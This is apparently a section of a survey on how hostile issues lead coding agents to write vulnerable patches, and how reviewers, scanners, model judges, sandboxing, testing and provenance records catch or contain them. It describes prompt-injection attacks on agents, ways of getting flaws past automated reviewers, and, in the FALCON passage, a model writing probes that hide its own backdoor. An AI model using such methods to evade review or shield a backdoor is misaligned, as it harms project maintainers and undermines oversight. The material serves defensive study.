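In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. They said the study was about code review and did not mention security. Each participant saw one of two versions. One pasted outside input straight into a database query, which let an attacker add their own commands. This is SQL injection, a standard textbook flaw. The other version accepted a negative amount, which would benefit the user.

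Of the 80 people who reviewed the code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) noticed that their code lacked a check for negative amounts. The researchers then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let them look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the missing check, but 60 of the 146 reviewers (41%) never found the flaw.

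Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which only about half of the participants found. Some who missed the negative amounts said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer who has found one problem may stop looking for a second.

A second look might have helped even without the warning. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects by giving groups different instructions from the start. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering website users and were told to assume that the code passed all its tests. The code had two flaws. It logged the user's unencrypted password when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated form of cryptography.

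| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the outdated cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A single instruction made a large difference, and the checklists had no significant further effect. The one person who noticed the logged password without any instruction worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about this mistake. Another participant, who missed the outdated cryptography, had assumed someone else would assess security separately.

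Hostile issues have led coding agents to write both kinds of flaw. Thirty-two of 33 reviewers missed a line that logs a password, though such a line may be easy to understand once someone points it out.

Reviewers looking for security problems still miss many. In an earlier experiment, 30 hired web developers searched a small application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. The more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some were more willing to report a problem.

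Reviewing an agent's answer to a hostile issue could be easier or harder than these tasks. The participants reviewed whole new features in which no part looked out of place, while a function that runs outside commands is easier to notice in a fix to an astronomy calculation. But a hostile issue also contains a request for the harmful part and a reason for it, which could make that part seem legitimate, and the participants saw no such issue. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

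### How much review agents' patches get

The experiments also assume that somebody reads the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and counts 12,975 with a recorded review. Only other agents reviewed 7,625 of these, only people reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. A person therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests. The share that someone read is probably higher, since maintainers can inspect a patch without commenting. However, 28% of the human comments steered the agent instead of evaluating its code.

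Some agents' code gets more human attention than others'. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Copilot's pull requests received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those from Devin and Codex typically received one or two quick ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. That comparison used 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The extra rounds could mean that reviewers took more care or that the code needed more correction.

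Developers may also be less likely to act on reviews by other agents. Zhong and colleagues report that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, against 56.5% of those from people. We can't tell from review records like these how many vulnerabilities reviewers missed, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that they offer limited insight into how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes.

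### What Semgrep and Bandit match

A scanner checks for security flaws without being prompted, but it can find only what its rules describe. Bandit and Semgrep are both static analysis tools. Bandit checks Python code for a set of known risks, such as calls that run system commands. Semgrep's rules look like fragments of code with blanks, so one rule can match every call to a dangerous function, whatever its arguments.

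Trad and colleagues ran the scanners Semgrep and Bandit on the successful attack patches from SWEADV, their collection of hostile issues. Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of the patches, depending on which model wrote them, and Bandit flagged 10.4% to 13.2%.

Semgrep did best on patches that ran commands or loaded untrusted data unsafely, because those have to call a recognisable function. It did worse on patches that wrote files in the wrong place or tied up the computer with pointless work. Whether writing a file is dangerous depends on who chooses the location, and a rule that flagged every file write would be useless because many legitimate programs write files.

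Wheeler's five countermeasures did better on Horn's vote-counting programs, partly because many of those programs misused C in ways that tools already recognise. An agent's patch, however, can be tidy Python and still do something its users would never want.

Bandit's results also vary between studies. Chen and colleagues used Bandit to decide which patches contained a vulnerability, so it should have flagged the patches counted in their headline success rates for any project that ran it with the same settings. But when Trad and colleagues partly rebuilt that attack, Bandit missed most of the flawed patches. Different settings or the wider range of flaws in the rebuilt version could explain the difference.

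### Accuracy, F1 and the mix of cases

Trad and colleagues also tried four models as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R. The judges could catch a hostile issue before the agent started work or a harmful patch after it finished. Their average accuracy was 44.5% when they saw only the issue, and 62.3% when the instructions also described the warning signs. They averaged 55.4% when they saw the patch and the scanner findings instead of the issue, and 65.9% when they saw all three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with all three, at 75.8%.

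Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector gets right. F1 is a score that ignores the honest cases it correctly clears. Let TP be the number of attacks it flags, FN the attacks it misses, FP the honest cases it flags and TN the honest cases it clears. Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Both scores depend on the share of test cases that are attacks. The results on patches fit a test set of every successful attack patch plus every test-passing patch that the same models wrote for the honest issues. That set has 1,163 attacks and 298 honest patches, so about 80% of it is attacks. A judge that called every patch hostile would have scored 80% on accuracy and 89% on F1. The best real judge scored lower on both, with 75.8% and 82.3%.

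The same reconstruction gives the false-alarm rates. GPT-5-Mini wrote 394 successful attack patches (52.5% of 750) and 83 test-passing patches for honest issues (55.3% of 150), or 477 in all. Semgrep's accuracy on these was 49.1%, which means 234 right and 243 wrong. Its F1 was 55.4%, so

2TP / (2TP + 243) = 0.554, which gives TP ≈ 151.

If 151 of the 234 correct results were attacks, the other 83 were honest patches, so Semgrep cleared every honest patch and all of its errors were missed attacks. The table applies this calculation to the other results. For the judges that were given only the issue, the calculation uses an assumed split of 750 hostile issues and 150 honest ones, which fits the published scores.

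| Detector | Material | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Patch | 29.3% | 11% | 1% |
| Semgrep | Patch | 49.5% | 36% | 0% |
| Four judges, average | Issue, with guidance | 62.3% | 55% | 2% |
| Four judges, average | Patch and scanner findings | 55.4% | 45% | 5% |
| Four judges, average | Issue, patch and scanner findings | 65.9% | 58% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Issue, patch and scanner findings | 75.8% | 70% | 3% |

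The judges' main weakness was that they let through more than half of the attacks. They flagged only about one in twenty honest patches. Trad and colleagues describe 55.4% as only slightly better than a 50-50 chance, but tossing a coin would flag half of the honest patches.

Chen and colleagues tested defences on equal numbers of hostile and honest cases. A ready-made detector of harmful language recognised none of the attacks, so its F1 was zero and its accuracy was 50% to 52%. A hostile issue reads like a bug report and contains nothing abusive. A filter for improbable text did worse than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, did better, with an accuracy of 60% to 71% and an F1 of at most 0.68.

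Chen and colleagues also had a model rephrase each issue before the agent saw it. The share of test-passing patches that were flawed fell only from 80% to 76% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 74% to 73% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These small drops are unsurprising, since a faithful rewording keeps the harmful request.

A judge's accuracy on one attack is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Given the issue, the patch and the scanner findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 98.1% accuracy on the older, partly rebuilt SWExploit attacks but 75.8% on SWEADV.

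### What false alarms would cost

Hostile issues are presumably rare on a real project, so most of a judge's alarms would be false. Suppose that a project gives its agent 10,000 issues, 10 of them hostile. A judge as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the table would catch 7 of the 10 and let the other 3 through. It would also flag about 335 of the 9,990 honest issues, since its false-alarm rate before rounding was 3.4%. Only 7 of its 342 alarms, or 2%, would be real, and checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 85 hours.

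The judge's accuracy in this example is 96.6%. A judge that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

Semgrep looks more attractive here because it raised no false alarms, but 298 honest patches are too few to establish a rate of zero. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of honest patches would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 298. At that rate, Semgrep would produce 100 false alarms in the example and catch three or four of the ten attacks. Its false-alarm rate would probably be even higher in a project that legitimately runs system commands.

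Model judges flag honest code much more often when the flaws are subtle. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired versions. Half of the repairs changed five lines or fewer. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files, but also 88% of the repaired ones. Some of the repaired files may have had other flaws. But for 46% of the vulnerable files it flagged, Opus 4.5 gave the wrong explanation, naming a problem other than the known vulnerability, and the other five models did worse.

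*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found a similar pattern in C and C++ functions. A DeepSeek model flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 27% of the repaired ones. With its reasoning mode on, it flagged 78% of the vulnerable functions but also 64% of the repaired ones. Reasoning made the model flag more functions of both kinds without making it much better at telling them apart.

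The SWEADV judges had an easier task, because the hostile patches they reviewed contain fairly visible additions that honest patches for the same bugs lack. In the other two studies, the secure and insecure versions of the files and functions look almost the same, so they are closer to entries in the Underhanded C Contest. A detector that finds 70% of SWEADV's additions might therefore find a much smaller share of flaws like Åkesson's mismatched number types.

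Models can find subtle flaws in some settings. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious. But that count does not show how many flaws the model missed or how many false leads people had to dismiss.

### Why judges accepted the harmful code

Trad and colleagues examined 600 cases in which a judge had the issue, the patch and the scanner findings but still cleared an attack. They took ten cases from every combination of judge, coding model and type of flaw, so all judges count equally. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the judges' stated reasons, and the researchers checked a sample of the results.

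In 359 cases (60%), the judge mistook the harmful code for part of an ordinary fix or feature. For example, one judge accepted the request for a new option as genuine and overlooked code that saved fingerprints of passwords and keys, which the option did not need.

In another 161 cases (27%), the judge required an explicit sign of malice, which a competent attacker would not provide. In 19 more cases, it identified the code as dangerous but attributed the danger to poor engineering.

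That last explanation could easily be correct for a similar patch from an honest source, but a maintainer should reject the patch either way. The judges had to decide whether a request was adversarial, and they were told not to flag an issue merely because it was vague or badly written. This probably helped keep false alarms low, but it also gave them a reason to excuse dangerous code. A maintainer can more usefully ask whether the repair needs the added behaviour and what that behaviour would let an outsider do.

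Guidance helped the judges, much as being told to look for security problems helped the people in the 2022 experiment. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the issues alone from 38.6% to 66.0%. The gain varied by type of flaw, and issues that led to pointless, resource-draining work remained the hardest to recognise because the extra work can look like normal input checking.

### How descriptions sway a model's verdict

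A model reviewing code is usually given other information too, which may include who wrote the change, how that person describes it, and whether earlier checks passed. Shahriar and colleagues tested how much this information matters by giving eight models the same code with different surrounding text. For C and C++, they used 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts.

All eight models changed some of their verdicts. When told that an earlier analysis had marked the code as vulnerable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions, and 32 points more of the harmless ones, than when told the code was safe. GPT-5.2 instead flagged less code when told that the code was vulnerable. The wording of the task had the most consistent effect, shifting all eight models' verdicts in the same direction. Information about the author strongly affected the five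 openly available models but had little or mixed effect on the three commercial ones.

Across all the comparisons on C and C++ code, each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. The surrounding text changed how readily the models flagged code but didn't change how well they could tell vulnerable code from safe code. In nine cases, for example, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on a vulnerable function from safe to vulnerable when told that a security expert had written it, but it correctly identified the flaw in only two of them.

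Information about the author shifted detection by an average of 17 points for subtle vulnerabilities, which require following what a program does, and by 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. A model's verdict can depend on the surrounding text when the answer isn't clear from the code.

Some newer models are less easily swayed by a claim that code is safe. When Alexopoulos and colleagues told models that a file was free of a specific kind of vulnerability, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 22 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 7, a drop that was not statistically significant. However, Opus 4.5 flagged most files whatever it was told, so its small drop is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears.

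Liu and Gao studied claims that a model could check for itself. They wrote notes about particular operations in a function, in the style of a static analysis tool. Some notes were true, some falsely said that a safety check was present, and some falsely said that one was missing. The study covered eleven model configurations, including several models from mid-2026.

False reassurance misled the models more than false alarms did. With DeepSeek's model in its ordinary mode, replacing true notes with false reassurance lowered detection of the vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. Four of the seven newer models lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They improved it for DeepSeek's model, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

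This seems to conflict with Shahriar and colleagues' finding that a "vulnerable" label increases false alarms in most models. The results may differ because some claims were more specific than others. When a note is about a missing check before a certain operation, the model can look at that operation in the code and verify the claim, but a bare verdict contains nothing specific to verify.

Telling a model to be sceptical did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and Gao's most promising instruction failed when they repeated the test on new functions. Having a model check each note against the code in a separate step before the main review worked better. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for DeepSeek's model, but the gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

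Another remedy is to hide the pull request's description from the reviewer. In a separate experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, an attacker who could rehearse against a copy of an automated reviewer got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past it. Removing the description restored detection in every affected case.

An attacker who only files an issue does not write the pull request's description, but an agent that has followed the issue may repeat the attacker's cover story there. Hiding the issue and the description from reviewers would stop the story from influencing them, but it would also remove useful evidence. In SWEADV, the judges caught 58% of the attacks when they could compare the patch with the issue, and 45% when they could not.

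## Which safeguards work even when the flaw goes unnoticed?

Several safeguards limit what a patch or an agent can do, so they work even when nobody suspects it. Each would have stopped some of the attacks described so far but not others, and most slow down honest work.

### Limits on what an issue can set in motion

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised designers to limit the harm a manipulated model can do. GitHub takes a similar approach with its Copilot coding agent. The table draws on GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* and GitHub's guide to the agent's settings.

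| What the rule covers | Default | How a project can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Only people with write access can do so | Let other people's issues start it automatically |
| Changing code | One project, in a working copy separate from the main version | No option described |
| Passwords and keys | Only those that someone has set aside for the agent | Set aside more |
| Internet access | A firewall limits which addresses it can reach | Add addresses or switch the firewall off |
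| Running CI on the patch | A person with write access must agree | Skip this step |
| Approving the patch | Neither the agent nor the person who gave it the task can do so | Let Copilot's code review count as an approval |

An agent confined to one project could not have caused the GitLost leak, which moved private material into a public project. A firewall alone might not have prevented it, because the agent leaked the data in a comment on GitHub, and GitHub always lets the agent reach the addresses it uses to work with GitHub.

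Approval before CI matters because tests run the patch. In Trad and colleagues' Astropy example, the repaired code called the harmful function every time, so an ordinary test would have called it too, possibly on a machine that held the project's passwords and keys. But GitHub acknowledges in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that approval delays the test results. Since March, administrators have been able to skip approval, though GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the project or reach its secrets.

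These limits do little against a request for a vulnerable patch, because a maintainer with write access may hand the hostile issue to the agent. It is safer for the maintainer to confirm the bug, describe its symptoms in a new issue and give the agent only that. The harmful demands then never reach the agent, even if the maintainer didn't recognise them as harmful. Unlike Chen and colleagues' automatic rephrasing, the new issue describes only the bug. Writing it takes the maintainer some time for every report, and it also leaves out honest reporters' suggestions.

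A project that requires an approval normally gets a second reader, because the person who assigned the task can't approve the patch. Since September, that second reader can be a model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and any later change to the patch cancels the approval. The risk is small for documentation, but for ordinary code the project would be relying on a model judge, and such judges often accept the false justification given in a hostile issue. GitHub's own card advises people to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human ones, not to replace them.

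Some agents start without anyone assigning a task. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes agents that run whenever someone files an issue, and in August GitHub (2026) announced that comments could start them too. By default, these agents ignore issues from people without write access, but an administrator can change this. In mid-2026, automations were available only in private and internal projects, where strangers can't file issues, though a colleague could still paste in text from outside.

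A limit is reliable only if something other than the model enforces it. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced a feature that lets agents that sort and label issues hold changes they rate as uncertain until a person approves them. GitHub calls this "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change an issue can do so without waiting for approval. The feature also covers only changes to issues, not pull requests or code.

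### Attacking the patch before merging it

A project can also add security tests, which try to misuse the program. The tests in SusVibes came from known vulnerabilities, so tests for a new patch need another source of attacks.

FALCON, which Le and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses a language model to produce them. For each function that a patch changes, the model writes short programs called probes, which run the function with hostile inputs or in a hostile environment. It does not have to predict the right result. FALCON runs each probe in isolation, records what happens, and checks the record in up to three stages:

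1. It looks for a crash caused by a memory error.
2. It applies 21 hand-written rules that recognise the effects of a successful attack, for instance in the commands that ran or the text that went into a log.
3. If the result is still unclear, a language model reads the record and decides.

A faulty probe can make safe code look vulnerable, for example by carrying out the dangerous operation itself. FALCON therefore discards such probes, along with any that never run the code under test. On SusVibes, it discarded 11.39% of probes. When an attack works, the coding agent receives the probe, the record and the reason, and revises the patch. This can repeat for up to five rounds.

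Le and colleagues first tried this on CWEval, a set of 119 security-sensitive programming tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. Feedback from a scanner raised that share by only 6.7 percentage points. Feedback from a model that read the source code didn't raise it at all, even though that model's approval rate rose by 16 points.

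Judging a record of one run is easier than judging code, which requires considering every possible run. GPT-5.2 was right 88.0% of the time when judging records and 61.2% of the time when judging source code.

The gains were much smaller on SusVibes, where agents work in real projects. The figures in the table are averages over three agent programs, and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

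| Model | Worked and secure, without FALCON | Worked and secure, with FALCON | Insecure share of working patches, without | Insecure share of working patches, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.4% | 17.2% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 25.3% | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 22.2% | 70% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 24.9% | 75% | 70% |

About two-thirds of the working patches therefore still had the old vulnerability after FALCON had attacked them. FALCON can find only flaws that its probes expose, and Le and colleagues say that surviving it does not prove a patch is safe. Running all the probes also takes time.

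These experiments concerned accidental flaws. FALCON might do better against the additions in SWEADV, because a probe that made the Astropy patch run an outside command would leave a record of that command, whatever reason the issue gave for the new function. FALCON would be less useful against a corrupt model. In the SusVibes runs, the same model wrote the patch, attacked it and judged the unclear results, so a model protecting its own backdoor could have written probes that would not expose it. A project worried about this would need a different model to attack the patch.

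### Fuzzing and its blind spots

Fuzzing is an older way to generate hostile inputs, and it doesn't need a language model. A fuzzer feeds the program huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes or other signs of trouble. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reached a new part.

This can greatly shorten the search for a trigger. Suppose that a fault appears for one 32-bit value, which consists of four bytes, and that the fuzzer can detect when it has got a byte right. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the fuzzer needs at most

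4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts,

instead of the 4,294,967,296 that trying every value could take. The trigger in XZ Utils gave no such partial clues, because a cryptographic signature is either valid or not. Fuzzing would not have found the right input.

Fuzzing also needs a way to detect wrong behaviour, because a miscounted vote is less obvious than a crash. Wheeler therefore recommends combining it with a memory checker and with assertions, which are statements in the program about what must always be true. The organisers of the Underhanded Rust Contest gave similar advice, though Wheeler notes that theirs was the only contest that attracted no entries.

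Fuzzing with assertions could have exposed Linus Åkesson's warhead detector, which ignores the right half of each scan. Fuzzers often make inputs by copying an existing one and changing part of it, so a fuzzer would soon produce two scans that differ only in their right halves. If an assertion required that scans with very different peaks not match, the fuzzer would report the fault. It would miss the date-dependent vote counters unless someone let it change the date.

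These safeguards mainly require computing time and the work of writing assertions. The memory checker that Wheeler suggests roughly halves a program's speed, which is usually acceptable during testing but may not be in everyday use. Projects also need to control who receives the results. Jia Tan, for example, had XZ's fuzzing reports sent to their own address.

### Making every change justify itself

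Someone who files a hostile issue usually asks for more than the bug fix requires, so a project can require a reason for everything in a patch. For example, it can block a patch until the tests have run every new branch (each path the program can take at a decision point). This would have delayed SWExploit patches in which the harmful code ran only on an input that the project's tests never supplied.

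An agent can get around this rule by adding its own test, which runs the harmful lines and records what they do as correct. The rule works better if someone else writes that test, though even the agent's version may help a reviewer by showing what the new code does. A strict rule also delays many legitimate patches, because code for rare failures is hard to test.

A tool can also remove one piece of the patch at a time and rerun the project's old tests, plus a test that reproduces the reported bug. If they all still pass, the fix doesn't need that piece, as far as those tests can show. In the Astropy example, the corrected calculation would pass without the function that runs outside commands. The tool must ignore the agent's other new tests, because one of them might require the harmful function.

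Automatic deletion would be a mistake, however, because functional tests often pass without security protections. Django's dummy password check, for example, affects only timing, so a tool that deleted all code the tests don't require might remove it and create a vulnerability. It would be safer to move each piece of such code to a separate patch, with its own explanation and review.

MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-critical C programs, handles dangerous features in a similar way. According to an analysis that Wheeler quotes, programmers may use such a feature only if they need it, it is safe, and they can quickly convince a colleague of both. A project could apply this to any new code that runs commands, opens network connections or handles passwords. The reviewer would hold any patch that lacked a convincing reason, without having to guess anyone's intentions. Strict rules can produce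 far too many false alarms, though, as one critic found with both the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C.

None of this works well when the harm is in a necessary line. Two of the University of Minnesota's patches made real repairs by releasing memory or correcting a count, so a tool that removed those lines would have brought back the original bug. Åkesson's flaw came from a line missing from one file, which no tool can flag by removing lines.

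### Records of where code came from

Signatures and build records can show who changed the code and how the program was built. GitHub signs the Copilot agent's changes, names the person who started the task as co-author, and links each change to a log of the agent's work. A maintainer who later finds a vulnerability can use these records to trace it to the issue that prompted the change. But a patch the agent writes in response to a malicious issue also gets a valid signature, so checking signatures doesn't reveal the flaw beforehand.

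Signatures are more useful against impostors than against trusted insiders. The intruder who altered the copy of Linux in 2003 used David Miller's name, and would have needed Miller's secret key to sign the change. Jia Tan had become a legitimate maintainer of XZ, so didn't need anyone else's key.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for build records. Its name for such a record is provenance, and the record identifies the source code, the service that built the program and the steps it followed. The levels for builds add up:

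- Level 1 requires a record to exist.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it, so that a developer can't easily write a false one.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach.

Such records would have made the XZ attack harder. If Linux distributions had accepted only archives that a hosted service had built from the public source, Jia Tan would have had to put the malicious build script in that source, where other developers might have noticed it. But the disguised test files were already public, and nobody had questioned them.

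With a SLSA record, unlike a reproducible build, users have to trust the build service. If that service used Thompson's compiler or the altered strip tool from the NixOS experiment, it would sign a record for a program with a backdoor, even if the people running the service were honest.

Records also protect nobody unless something checks them. Four leading coding agents left out that check, a flaw known as Plugin4Shell. People extend these agents with plugins from online catalogues. To stop a plugin's owner from swapping in malicious code later, a catalogue can pin the plugin to one reviewed version, using a 40-character code computed from its contents and history. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never confirmed that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's code could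 therefore supply something else, and the agent would still report the pinned version. AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, says that the victim didn't have to click on anything.

The attacker needs control of a plugin that people already trust, for example through a stolen account or a change of owner. This is a real obstacle, but Jia Tan overcame a similar one. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is a single line that compares the download with the pin and stops if they differ.

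Anthropic and OpenAI have made this repair, but Google won't, because it is retiring Gemini CLI. When Digital Matters checked the companies' pages on 27 September for *Plugin4Shell* (2026), it found no sign of a repair for Copilot, although GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to this kind of substitution. It also found that the release notes for Anthropic's repaired version didn't mention the repair, so users who read them had no particular reason to update quickly.

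### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what it must do. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input without running the program on any of them. For Horn's vote-counting contest, part of the specification might be:

for every list of votes v and every date d, total_K(v, d) = the number of K's in v,

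where total_K is the total the program prints for Kerry. With the same statement for the other two candidates, no program that changed votes on Election Day could pass. The proof would fail, and nobody would need to guess the trigger. But if the author of the specification forgot the date and proved the statement only for an ordinary day, a date-dependent program could still pass.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it can miss a flaw that the specification doesn't rule out. John Meacham's redaction program made every hidden pixel black, so a proof that it did so would succeed even though the output file leaked information about the original pixels. To rule out the leak, the specification would also have to require, for example, that two images differing only inside the blacked-out rectangle produce identical files. Similarly, a proof that a password function gives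 the right answers doesn't show that it always takes the same time.

For example, developers of the seL4 operating system kernel proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C matched their specification. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the necessary tools. That proof did not show that the kernel could keep one program's data secret from another. A separate proof in 2013 did, but it did not cover secrets that leak through timing.

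Few projects have the resources to verify everything, but some can prove a few important properties. Wheeler reports that Solidity's developers thought an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether certain logical statements can be true, could help detect some of the contest's attacks. Tynan Richards's winning currency exchange would be a good candidate. The one property its customers needed was that no new fee could take effect until seven days after its announcement, and a correct check would have shown that the code violated it.

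If a coding agent derives the specification for its patch from the issue, a hostile issue can make the harmful behaviour part of what the program is supposed to do. Maintainers would therefore have to write or at least approve the security properties themselves. Thompson's attack also remains possible, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the binary unless someone has verified the compiler or checked its output.

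### Giving a hidden flaw less to exploit

Containment limits the damage from flaws that go unnoticed. An attacker gains little by taking over a program that runs with few permissions. If the system running Astropy didn't let it start other programs or connect to the internet, the hidden function in the agent's patch could do far less.

Landlock, the Linux feature that Jia Tan's typing error disabled in XZ, provides this kind of protection. The error went unnoticed because the program worked just as well without Landlock. A project that depends on containment should therefore test it directly, for example by having the program attempt something forbidden and checking that the attempt fails.

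Separating components helps too. The XZ backdoor gained OpenSSH's permissions because a library normally has all the permissions of the program that loads it. Plugins for coding agents have the same problem. Red Hat (2026) points out that the parts of a Claude Code plugin run without isolation and with all the user's permissions.

Containment is difficult because useful programs need permissions, and someone has to work out which ones. A missing permission breaks a feature, so people are tempted to grant too many. Copilot's command-line tool requests approval before it changes files or runs potentially dangerous commands, but according to GitHub's card, people who let it work on its own typically grant it full permission. Containment also depends on whatever enforces it. The 2003 backdoor was meant for the Linux kernel, which sets the limits for every other program on the machine.

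Containment can't prevent harm that a program does through its normal work. A function that needs to handle passwords can record them in a log it is allowed to write to. The vote counters only had to read votes and print totals, and Åkesson's detector only had to answer yes or no, so containment would not have stopped them from giving wrong results.
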